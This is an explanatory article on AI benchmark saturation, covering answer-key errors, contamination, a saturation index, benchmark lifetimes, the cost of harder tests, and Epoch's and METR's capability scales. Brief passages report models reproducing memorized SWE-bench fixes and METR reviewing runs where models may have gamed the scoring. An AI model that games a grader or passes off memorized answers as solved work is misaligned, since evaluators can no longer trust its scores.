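# Benchmark saturation in AI: how quickly tests are maxed out and what follows

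## What a saturated benchmark is and where the claim comes from

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside researchers run AI models on the same tasks and compare the scores, and much of what the public hears about the pace of AI is based on these comparisons. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top of the scale that nobody can reliably tell their scores apart. The scores then no longer show which model is better, or whether this year's model improves on last year's.

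The worry about saturation is closely associated with Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and with the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that Clark helped to found. Their claim, as commonly stated, is that new tests max out so quickly that measurement holds back the understanding of AI. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "max out" means, and people have used the term in several ways.

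### How a score comes about

ImageNet, which computer scientists at Stanford and Princeton created in 2009, is a collection of more than 14 million images, and a model has to name the main object in each test picture. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems. In all three, software compares the model's answers with a stored key, and the score is the share that are correct. Other benchmarks combine several tests. SuperGLUE, for example, averages the scores on a suite of language-understanding tests.

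Whether a benchmark looks saturated can depend on how it is scored. ImageNet has two scoring rules. "Top-1" counts only the model's first guess, while "top-5" counts a hit if the right label is among its five best guesses. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* put the best top-1 score at 90.2% and the best top-5 score at 98.8%, so ImageNet looks saturated under top-5 but not under top-1.

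Many benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. ImageNet's came from a single Stanford graduate student, who practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and made top-5 errors on 5.1% of them. The Index's editors called this "a very rough baseline", but it is the one that a Microsoft team said it had beaten in 2015. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, note that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that even where a baseline exists, automated metrics and skewed data can distort the comparison.

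### Why the ceiling lies below 100%

Some answer keys are wrong. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong or ambiguous, according to Clark, in *Import AI 455*. For MMLU the usual estimate, from a hand-checked revision called MMLU-Redux, is that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error. A model that answered every sound MMLU question correctly would therefore finish somewhere around 94%, plus a little for the times its answer happened to match a bad key. That is the ceiling: the highest score a model can honestly reach. A score well above it is a warning sign, because the easiest way to agree with a wrong key is to have seen it in training. (Researchers call the presence of test questions or answers in training data contamination.)

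The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a much more alarming figure. Its highlights include "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", ranging from 2% for MMLU Math to 42% for GSM8K. The GSM8K figure looks odd because the best models get near-perfect scores on that benchmark, which would hardly be possible if two in five of its questions were broken.

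The figure comes from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, and it measures something else. Truong and colleagues wanted a cheap way of finding bad questions. They took a table of right and wrong answers, for GSM8K 90 models by 997 questions, and assumed that the total score captures a single underlying ability. On that assumption the chance that a model gets a question right depends only on the gap between its ability θ and the question's difficulty z:

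P(correct) = σ(θ − z), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1.

Across the whole set of models, success on one question should therefore never correlate with failure on another. If strong models miss a question that weak models get right, the question may be flawed. The team ranked the questions by this kind of misfit and gave experts the 50 most suspicious from each benchmark.

The resulting measure, precision at 50, is the share of those 50 that the experts confirmed as faulty. It measures how well the detector works and can't be used as the benchmark's error rate, because the detector selected the 50 for looking faulty.

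The 42 also doesn't seem to be a percentage. With 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points, so every share must be even, but the Index's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The original figure prints the count of faulty questions beside each bar, and the Index appears to have copied the counts and added percent signs. Forty-two out of 50 is 84%, the best precision that Truong and colleagues report.

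Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K for an error rate of about 5%, but the annotations they use from that revision mark 88 of 997 questions as faulty, or nearly 9%. Their own expert found 16 more, bringing the rate to a little over 10%. They also checked the first 100 questions individually and judged about 30 invalid, but 93% of those faults were in the grading software, which, for example, marked "$7" correct and "$7.00" wrong. Only about two of the 100 had an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. The highest achievable score therefore depends on the grader as well as the questions, and better grading software can raise it without any change to the questions.

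Even a low rate of errors in a benchmark badly distorts model rankings when scores are near the maximum, because the real differences between models are small too. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward.

### What saturation is not

A benchmark may still separate models after they pass the human baseline, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, so passing it does not amount to saturation. Models passed ImageNet's human score of 94.9% under the top-5 rule in 2015 and kept improving, to 98.8% about five years later. Passing a baseline also doesn't mean that models beat people on every task. In early 2021 the best model on SuperGLUE scored 90.3 against 89.8 for people, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warns that this was an average over the suite and did not put models ahead on every task.

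Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the ceiling. A score s on n questions has a standard error, the typical size of chance variation, of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a model scoring 90% on 1,000 questions, that is about 0.95 points. If we treat two such models as independent samples, their scores must differ by about 2.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. If the top five models on such a benchmark are within two points of each other, their scores therefore don't reliably show which is better.

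If the models are alike but their scores are well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Tests of professional work may be an example. Stanford HAI reports scores between 60% and 90% in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law, with the top 15 models as little as three points apart on each test. The tasks remain unsolved, and either the models share a weakness or the tests are too noisy to separate them, perhaps. The difference between stagnating and reaching the ceiling matters in practice because stagnation can end. A new kind of model, say one that reasons at length or uses tools, can score well above the others and make the old test informative again, whereas a test at its ceiling has no room to show such an improvement. Akhtar and colleagues admit that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, since reliable estimates of noise and ceilings are rare.

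A high score alone also cannot establish mastery of the skill the test was supposed to measure, which is what most readers care about. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, saturated within a year of its release. *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on rethinking how language models are tested, points to extensive evidence that the top models still lacked human-level language ability. In computer vision, researchers built variants of ImageNet with distracting backgrounds, blurred and corrupted pictures, or drawings in place of photographs, because a high score on the original didn't show how well a model would handle such images. More recently, a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

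Saturation can reflect real progress. If a test's tasks resemble the real work, its answer key is sound, and the answers were not in the training data, then a score at the ceiling means that models can now do the work, at least as far as the test covers it. The test was built to find that out. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real problems in published software, is plausibly such a test. Clark describes it as effectively saturated at 93.9%, up from about 2% at its launch in late 2023. Evidence from outside the test makes the score believable. Clark reports that most of the people Clark meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI systems. This is an insider's testimony rather than a survey, but it is the right kind of evidence.

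### Where the claim comes from

Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 458* that the academics planning the AI Index wanted graphs of AI progress that Clark already had in a spreadsheet, covering Atari games, ImageNet and machine translation. Clark became a co-founder of the Index because of those graphs. Such charts can show progress only while test scores have room to rise, so it is not surprising that the people who made them noticed early when tests were maxed out.

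An early statement of the claim dates from 4 January 2021, when Clark (2021) reported in *Import AI 230* that SuperGLUE had been "solved (perhaps too quickly)". Clark thought this was good, because a high score across such different tests suggests some generality, but also bad, because SuperGLUE had been the replacement for the saturated GLUE. Clark asked how anyone would know what further progress meant once the benchmark was saturated, and said the field needed more and harder tests.

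Clark's evidence for "saturated" in that item was a Google model that scored 90 against a human baseline of 89.8. Strictly speaking, the model had only passed a baseline. In the same paragraph, Clark named the Dynabench suite, whose tasks were far from solved, as a replacement.

A stronger version of the claim appeared two months later in the 2021 edition of the AI Index, which Clark co-chaired. The editors wrote of language processing that "technical advances have started to outpace the benchmarks to test for them". Axios (2021) softened this to advances "threatening to outpace" the benchmarks. "We're running out of tests as fast as we can build them," Clark told a reporter for VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* (2021), with GLUE and SuperGLUE as the examples. The strong form of the claim therefore dates from March 2021 and is close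 to Clark's own words, not a later paraphrase, though "as fast as" strictly means that the two rates are equal, while the Index described advances as outpacing the tests.

The other half of the popular version, that poor measurement holds back understanding, has a somewhat different origin. In the same interview, Clark said that a lack of shared tests would "hold us back as a community", but was talking about bias and other ethical issues, for which common tests did not yet exist. Missing tests and saturated tests both leave people ignorant, but they need different remedies. Clark's January question about SuperGLUE is closer to the popular version, although it concerns one benchmark and does not amount to a general claim.

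By 2023 the word's meaning had shifted again. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, said the team compared each year's best result with the previous year's on some 50 benchmarks and found minimal progress on most of them. The best ImageNet score was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 points in 2022. Saturation here means that yearly gains have shrunk, which could happen because a test is at its ceiling, because progress has stalled, or because the field has moved on to other problems. This meaning also has little to do with how quickly a test is maxed out. ImageNet was 13 years old in 2022, so its plateau is not an example of a test being maxed out in months.

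The 2026 edition again discusses how quickly benchmarks saturate, but it gives two different accounts. The first highlight of the chapter on technical performance states that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". A few pages later, the discussion of benchmarking says that harder tests often stay useful "for only a few years", which is several times longer.

The evidence beside the highlight does not support the shorter figure either. It is a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many academic subjects. That is a fast rise, but it does not show that scores had reached a ceiling. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI gave the leading score as 44.7% and expected saturation perhaps a year or two later. Scores have climbed a good deal since, but the exam was still separating models well when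 Stanford HAI chose it as its illustration.

Clark's recent writing can cause the same confusion. In May 2026 Clark wrote that AI systems became dramatically better on a whole series of benchmarks after "a few months or at most a year". One of these is MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The best score there rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026, a large improvement but still about 36 points below the maximum.

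People who build tests make their own version of the claim. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, on the grounds that benchmarks "are not keeping pace in difficulty", citing scores above 90% on MMLU. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (AI Index, 2025) had described the same situation more positively, saying that the saturation of MMLU, GSM8K and others had pushed researchers towards new methods and that more challenging benchmarks "are continually proposed". Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, devoted part of a May 2026 podcast, *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, to why saturation is less alarming than it seems.

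Discussions of benchmark saturation mix two claims. The weak claim is that benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that a test stops separating the best models soon after its release, and perhaps sooner than tests used to. Checking this requires knowing when particular tests were released and when they stopped separating the best models.

The strong claim is that benchmarks saturate faster than people can build replacements, so fewer and fewer tests can distinguish the best models. Rapid saturation, even within months, does not establish this. If a harder test is ready each time an old one saturates, the weak claim is true and the strong one false, and the main problems are the expense of building tests and the difficulty of comparing scores across them. Supporting the strong claim also requires evidence about how long a good replacement takes to build, how much it costs, and whether anyone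 can still write and grade tasks that the best models fail.

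## How quickly benchmarks saturate

When each of five well-known benchmarks came out, leading models failed more than half of its tasks. The top score is now above 90% on four of them.

| Benchmark | Launch | Score at launch | Recent top score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 91.6% or higher (November 2025) | 62 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 93% (2025) | 25 at most |
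| SWE-bench | Late 2023 | About 2% | 93.9% (April 2026) | About 30 |
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | September 2024 | 21.5% | 95.5% (December 2025) | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) | 22 |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The figures for SWE-bench and CORE-Bench come from Clark, and MMLU's starting score is GPT-3's, the best-known language model of the time.

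The last column overstates how long some of these tests were useful. The AI Index already counted MMLU as saturated in spring 2025, about four and a half years after its launch. (The 91.6% comes from Codesota's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which ranks that score fifth, so the best score is somewhat closer to MMLU's ceiling of about 94%.) On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 passed the experts' 81.2% in late 2024, about a year after launch, and Stanford HAI puts the best 2025 score at 93%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 94%, and Anthropic considers the test saturated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

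Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that SWE-bench took two years to saturate and CORE-Bench took fifteen months, though it defines saturation only as a score close to 100%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still have room to rise after nearly two years. For these five tests, "a few years" describes the time to saturation better than "months".

### Scores that don't belong together

The two SWE-bench scores come from different sets of problems. Claude 2 scored 2% on the original benchmark, while the 93.9% in CodingFleet's list of Claude results is for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released this subset in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500, leaving out those with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. CodingFleet's list for the subset starts at 33.4%, so the like-for-like rise is from about a third to 94% in some 20 months.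 Part of the climb from 2% came from removing problems that a model could hardly solve.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. According to Stanford HAI, the best score on the subset in February 2026 was 76.8% when every model used the same simple agent program, while the best result overall was 80.9%.

That month OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the subset it had built. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Progress had slowed, with scores rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a function name, and others checked for features nobody had asked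 for.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

The later score of 93.9% is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. To reach 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview must have passed around 50 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description. A strong model may sometimes guess what the original programmers did, but it may also have memorized their solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled the software release that introduced a parameter the hidden tests required.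 OpenAI also says that the subset gave a strong signal of progress after its release, so the earlier gains still count, but the last ten points or so are weaker evidence. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Fable 5 has already scored 80.3%, The Decoder reports. The next-best Claude model scored 11 points lower, so the test still separates models.

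CORE-Bench's fifteen months are misleading for a different reason. The team behind it had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 using its own agent program. About a week later, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* announced that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had run the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code and done much better. Automatic grading gave 78%, and human reviewers raised this to 95%, according to Aigazine. A benchmark can evidently be close to its ceiling for some time before anyone sets up the model and the grading well enough to notice.

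Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are hard to compare mainly because some models use tools. The 8% from January 2025 is for models without tools, whereas Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 74.2% for a model with them. The best comparison with the launch score is the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, which got 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, as Vellum reports from Anthropic's figures. Models with web search may also find the answers online. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model card, describes how the company blocks sites known to discuss the exam and marks an answer wrong if the model took it from one.

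The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in a test by Artificial Analysis in October 2026, but this score is not directly comparable with scores on the original exam.

A model's score can depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's GPQA Diamond score was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

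### Thousands of benchmarks, hundreds of curves

Five famous tests are a poor sample because people mostly talk about benchmarks whose scores have improved. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from 2008 to mid-2021. It concludes that a large fraction quickly trended towards near-saturation, especially in the later years.

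The sample behind the curves is a good deal smaller than 3,765. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. To study how scores develop over time, the team required at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks with 1,079 curves (some benchmarks have several metrics). An algorithm then sorted the curves by shape:

- 460 curves, or 43%, kept climbing.
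- 378 curves, or 35%, rose early and then flattened.
- 241 curves, or 22%, stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

About a third of the curves look saturated, but the method cannot establish that they are. Ott and colleagues scaled each curve between its own lowest and highest result, so a plateau at 60% looks the same as one at 99%. They acknowledge that a plateau need not be a ceiling, and there is a serious possibility that some curves flattened because researchers lost interest. Many of the benchmarks had hardly any users, and the team estimated that the database they used, Papers With Code, held only about a third of all record results.

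The one-year minimum may also exclude the fastest cases. If models maxed out a benchmark in eight months and researchers then dropped it, it would not be among the 654. I think the 35% is a rough figure that could be too high or too low, and the 22% is a reason to be careful about declaring a benchmark finished because its scores have leveled off.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues set out to measure saturation itself, on 60 text benchmarks for language models that were between one month and nine and a half years old. For each benchmark they took the scores of the five best models and compared the gap between the first and the fifth with the variation to be expected from chance:

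R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff], with n_eff = n^0.5

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, n is the number of questions, and S is the saturation index. The index is close to 1 if the top models' scores are bunched together and close to 0 if they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The team calculated standard errors using an effective test size, n_eff, which is the square root of the number of questions, n, whereas the ordinary formula uses n itself. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because their standard errors are tiny.

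Using an effective size instead of the full number of questions can change the result greatly. If the best model scores 93% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth scores 89%, the effective size is about 32. The standard error of the gap is then 7.2 points, R is 0.56 and S is 0.73, which is high saturation. With all 1,000 questions in the formula, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is 3.1 and S is about 0.00005, which is no saturation. This four-point gap on 1,000 questions is statistically significant by the usual 95% standard.

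The same problem can arise on any test with more than about 120 questions, where a benchmark can be labelled highly saturated even though a standard test would find the difference between models statistically significant. An index of 0.7 corresponds to an R of about 0.6. On a 1,000-question test, the square root makes the standard error 5.6 times larger than normal, so two models can be 3.4 ordinary standard errors apart and the benchmark still counts as highly saturated. There is a case for some discount, since similar questions don't provide fully independent evidence, but the square root is a compromise and isn't based on an estimate of that dependence.

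Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the choice of n. When they switched to the full n, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. Most moved to a neighbouring one. The check supports claims about which benchmarks are more saturated than others. It gives much less support to the headline result that 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation, because that result is a count of labels.

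The index also doesn't match the team's own definition, because the formula doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top score was only about 79%. The team acknowledges that this suggests stagnation.

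GPQA Diamond is another example. The top five scores in the study's data range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.8 by the formula above. The best score has since risen to 93% or more. A benchmark in the "high" group may therefore still be useful for another year. The 29 are best understood as benchmarks on which the leading models' scores were close together, by a generous standard.

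### What seems to matter, and what doesn't

Among benchmarks from the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, a smaller difference than one might expect. The trend with age is not statistically significant, although Akhtar and colleagues describe age as one of the two most consistent predictors in their joint analysis.

Their other main predictor is the number of questions, and larger tests appear less saturated. This is partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of questions. If the first and fifth models score 93% and 89%, the index is 0.91 for a test with 100 questions, 0.73 for 1,000 and 0.37 for 10,000. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound, but the correlation is not independent evidence for it.

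Many test builders keep their questions private so that the answers can't leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and their conference slides call the protective effect of private test sets a myth. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so reclassifying one of them would change the private group's saturated share by 25 percentage points. The study gives no good reason to believe that private tests last longer, but it could easily have missed a large benefit. Keeping questions private may still be worthwhile because it makes a high score more believable.

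The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and the 31 with free-form answers were of similar age and about equally saturated. Multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average than English-only ones, which explains most of why they seemed more resistant to saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were more resistant than others of comparable age. This fits the idea that difficulty matters more than format, although other explanations are possible.

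### Is saturation speeding up?

The usual evidence that benchmarks are saturating faster is a comparison across decades. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* points out that models took more than 15 years to beat people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Switchboard, a collection of telephone speech, but only about a year on the language tests GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. That is a huge change, although passing a human baseline isn't the same as saturation. But it happened before 2020, and benchmark lifetimes have not obviously shortened since. GLUE, released in 2018, lasted less than a year, MMLU more than four years, and CORE-Bench just over one.

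Akhtar and colleagues cannot determine whether newer benchmarks saturate faster, because they looked at each benchmark only once. A six-year-old benchmark that is saturated today may have saturated last month or five years ago. The small difference between young and old benchmarks is consistent with newer tests saturating faster, but also with many new tests being too easy from the start. The selection of benchmarks adds to the uncertainty, because those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and tests that saturated and fell out of use years ago are probably missing.

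Lists of saturated benchmarks can make saturation seem to be speeding up when it isn't, because they include only the recent benchmarks that saturated quickly. If benchmark lifetimes were always spread evenly from one to eight years, all the benchmarks from 2018 would have saturated by 2026, after an average of 4.5 years. Of those from 2024, only the ones with lifetimes of one or two years would have saturated, after an average of 1.5 years. Anyone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that lifetimes had fallen by two-thirds. Avoiding this error requires also counting the benchmarks that haven't saturated yet.

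Starting difficulty matters just as much. If progress doubles the odds of a correct answer every four months, the best model's score takes about 35 months to reach 90% on a test where it starts at 2%, but only about eight months where it starts at 70%.

Builders choose where on this curve a benchmark starts. When MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, launched in 2024, the best models scored around 70%, and by early 2026 the top 15 all scored between 87% and 91.2%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and regards a benchmark that launches at 80% as already dead. It also cites a suggestion from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that questions should be so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. If builders follow such advice, benchmarks may last as long as they do now, or even longer, while models improve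 faster and faster.

The same arithmetic can roughly correct the table at the start of this section. The odds of a correct answer doubled about every 16 months on MMLU, but every two to six months on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. This suggests that progress is accelerating, as does Anthropic's statement that the length of software tasks that models can complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. However, the five benchmarks test different skills, and the four newer ones are well known partly because their scores rose quickly.

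Testing whether benchmark lifetimes have shortened would require the launch date, first score and full score history of many benchmarks, including forgotten ones. Researchers would define saturation in advance, for example as the point when the top five models became statistically indistinguishable near an independently estimated ceiling. They could then compare benchmarks from different years that started at similar scores, and count unsaturated ones as having lasted at least until the end of the study, as medical researchers do with patients still alive at the end of a trial. Neither Ott and colleagues nor Akhtar and colleagues did this. There is good evidence that language model benchmarks often saturate within about two years, and scores on them probably rise faster now than in 2020, but a general fall in benchmark lifetimes since then remains unproven.

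## How replacements are built and what they cost

Whether benchmarks saturate faster than people can replace them depends on what it takes to build a good replacement. Builders have to write the tasks, check the answers, set up a grader and usually pay people to attempt the tasks for a human baseline.

GPQA, the collection that GPQA Diamond comes from, cost roughly $100,000, or about $220 for each of its 448 questions. The price shocked many academics. The money paid for specialists to write questions, review one another's, and try questions from outside their own field. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, explains that this last step showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Grading was cheap because the questions are multiple-choice.

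The human baseline becomes a major expense when tasks are long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays programmers to do software tasks and times them. Two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work. A METR researcher estimated in 2026 that this would easily cost over $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

That estimate may be high. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and at that rate 3,200 hours cost $160,000. A million dollars implies more than $300 an hour. The researcher gave no breakdown, but specialists charge more than the minimum, and METR presumably also pays for failed attempts. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than pay. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which is affordable, but Lee doubts that many experienced programmers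 would take on a task lasting several weeks, because they might have to quit their jobs.

Running a finished test also takes work. METR gives each model six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all. This takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the day it would take in theory, because the software breaks and people have to review runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring.

### Four ways to make a harder test

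Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes four features of older reasoning benchmarks: the tasks were text-only, experts could do them within several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and experts did better than models. Epoch AI considers this combination obsolete and advises benchmark builders to give up at least one of the features, which generally takes more time and money.

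The cheapest replacements test models on something other than text. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part was first used. The best models got about 40% right. The team had no proper human baseline, but thinks people can do the task in well under half an hour.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, uses longer tasks. A model receives a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it can't read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Grading is still automatic, because software can compare the two programs' outputs. Builders can raise the difficulty by choosing bigger programs, and the options range from ten-line utilities to systems with millions of lines.

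In spring 2026, the hardest program that models could definitely reproduce had about 16,000 lines of code. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work, guesses reproducing it would take an experienced programmer several weeks without AI. Models had not fully reproduced the largest programs, which had roughly 100,000 lines, but Adamczewski expected they might with a bigger computing budget. Before the benchmark came out, models had already maxed out many of the tasks from early in the project.

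Other tests give up easy grading. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked Google's anonymous entry by the same process as the students' work, so the organisers of the AI test didn't have to invent a grading system. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from the freelance site Upwork, and people judge whether the client would have accepted the model's work. When Burnham discussed it in spring 2026, the failures were easy to spot. For example, a model asked to draw the Superman logo had produced an unrecognisable blob. Grading will become harder, and probably more expensive, once the work is nearly good enough.

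FrontierMath: Open Problems drops the requirement that experts can do the tasks. Mathematicians contribute problems that people have tried and failed to solve, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. If a problem asks for an object with certain properties, for example, a program can test for those properties even if no one knows how to find the object. Many mathematicians can work on problems in parallel, but Burnham reviews every problem. Good ideas are also scarce, because a problem has to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by computer.

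In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still presented Open Problems as an active benchmark, with problems chosen because they had a reasonable chance of requiring new ideas. Its weakness is that each problem can cleanly test models only once, because after someone publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training. A fair comparison therefore requires giving several models the same fresh problems at the same time. Epoch AI accepts that the results may not reduce to a simple percentage and treats each solution as a case study.

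Some optimisation tests avoid this problem because they have no final answer, so a score can pass the human baseline and keep rising. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well it can train other models.

### One scale for many tests

Another response to saturation is to join old and new tests into one long record. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using the same kind of S-shaped curve that Truong and colleagues applied to individual questions:

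expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Here is a made-up example with α = 1 for both tests:

| Model | Ability | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 50% |
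| C | 5 | 99% | 88% |

The real calculation works backward from the scores to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. It doesn't need every score in the table. If A had taken only the old test and C only the new one, B's two scores would still show that the new test is three units harder, and so put A and C four units apart.

The method still needs unsaturated tests, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. In this example, a one-point error in a score changes the estimated ability by about 0.04 units when the score is 50%, by 0.2 at 95% and by a full unit at 99%. Without the new test, it would be almost impossible to tell C from a much stronger model. Errors in the answer key also distort the estimate. If they limit scores to 94% but the curve runs to 100%, even a perfect model will seem only about 2.75 units above the test's difficulty.

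A single number also makes sense only if benchmark scores rise and fall together. They do, but Epoch AI is unsure why. Models may have something like general intelligence, or AI companies may collect training data for every popular subject before each release. In the second case, the index could be a poor guide to work the companies haven't trained their models to do.

### Measuring tasks in human time

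METR's time horizon puts models on a scale that people already understand. Each task's difficulty is the time that skilled people need for it, which METR usually calculates as the geometric mean of their successful attempts. (If two people take four and nine hours, the result is six.) METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log H − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length in human time at which the model should have a 50% chance of success. H does not measure how long the model itself works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

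A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The scale has no maximum, but METR can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% only if it has enough long tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

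Saturation makes this kind of test less precise. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, succeeded at over 80% of the tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than twice the length of the longest tasks, which took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR's Ajeya Cotra adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there were few long tasks and that their human times were more often guesses.

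Scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together when it saturates, but METR's estimates spread out. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

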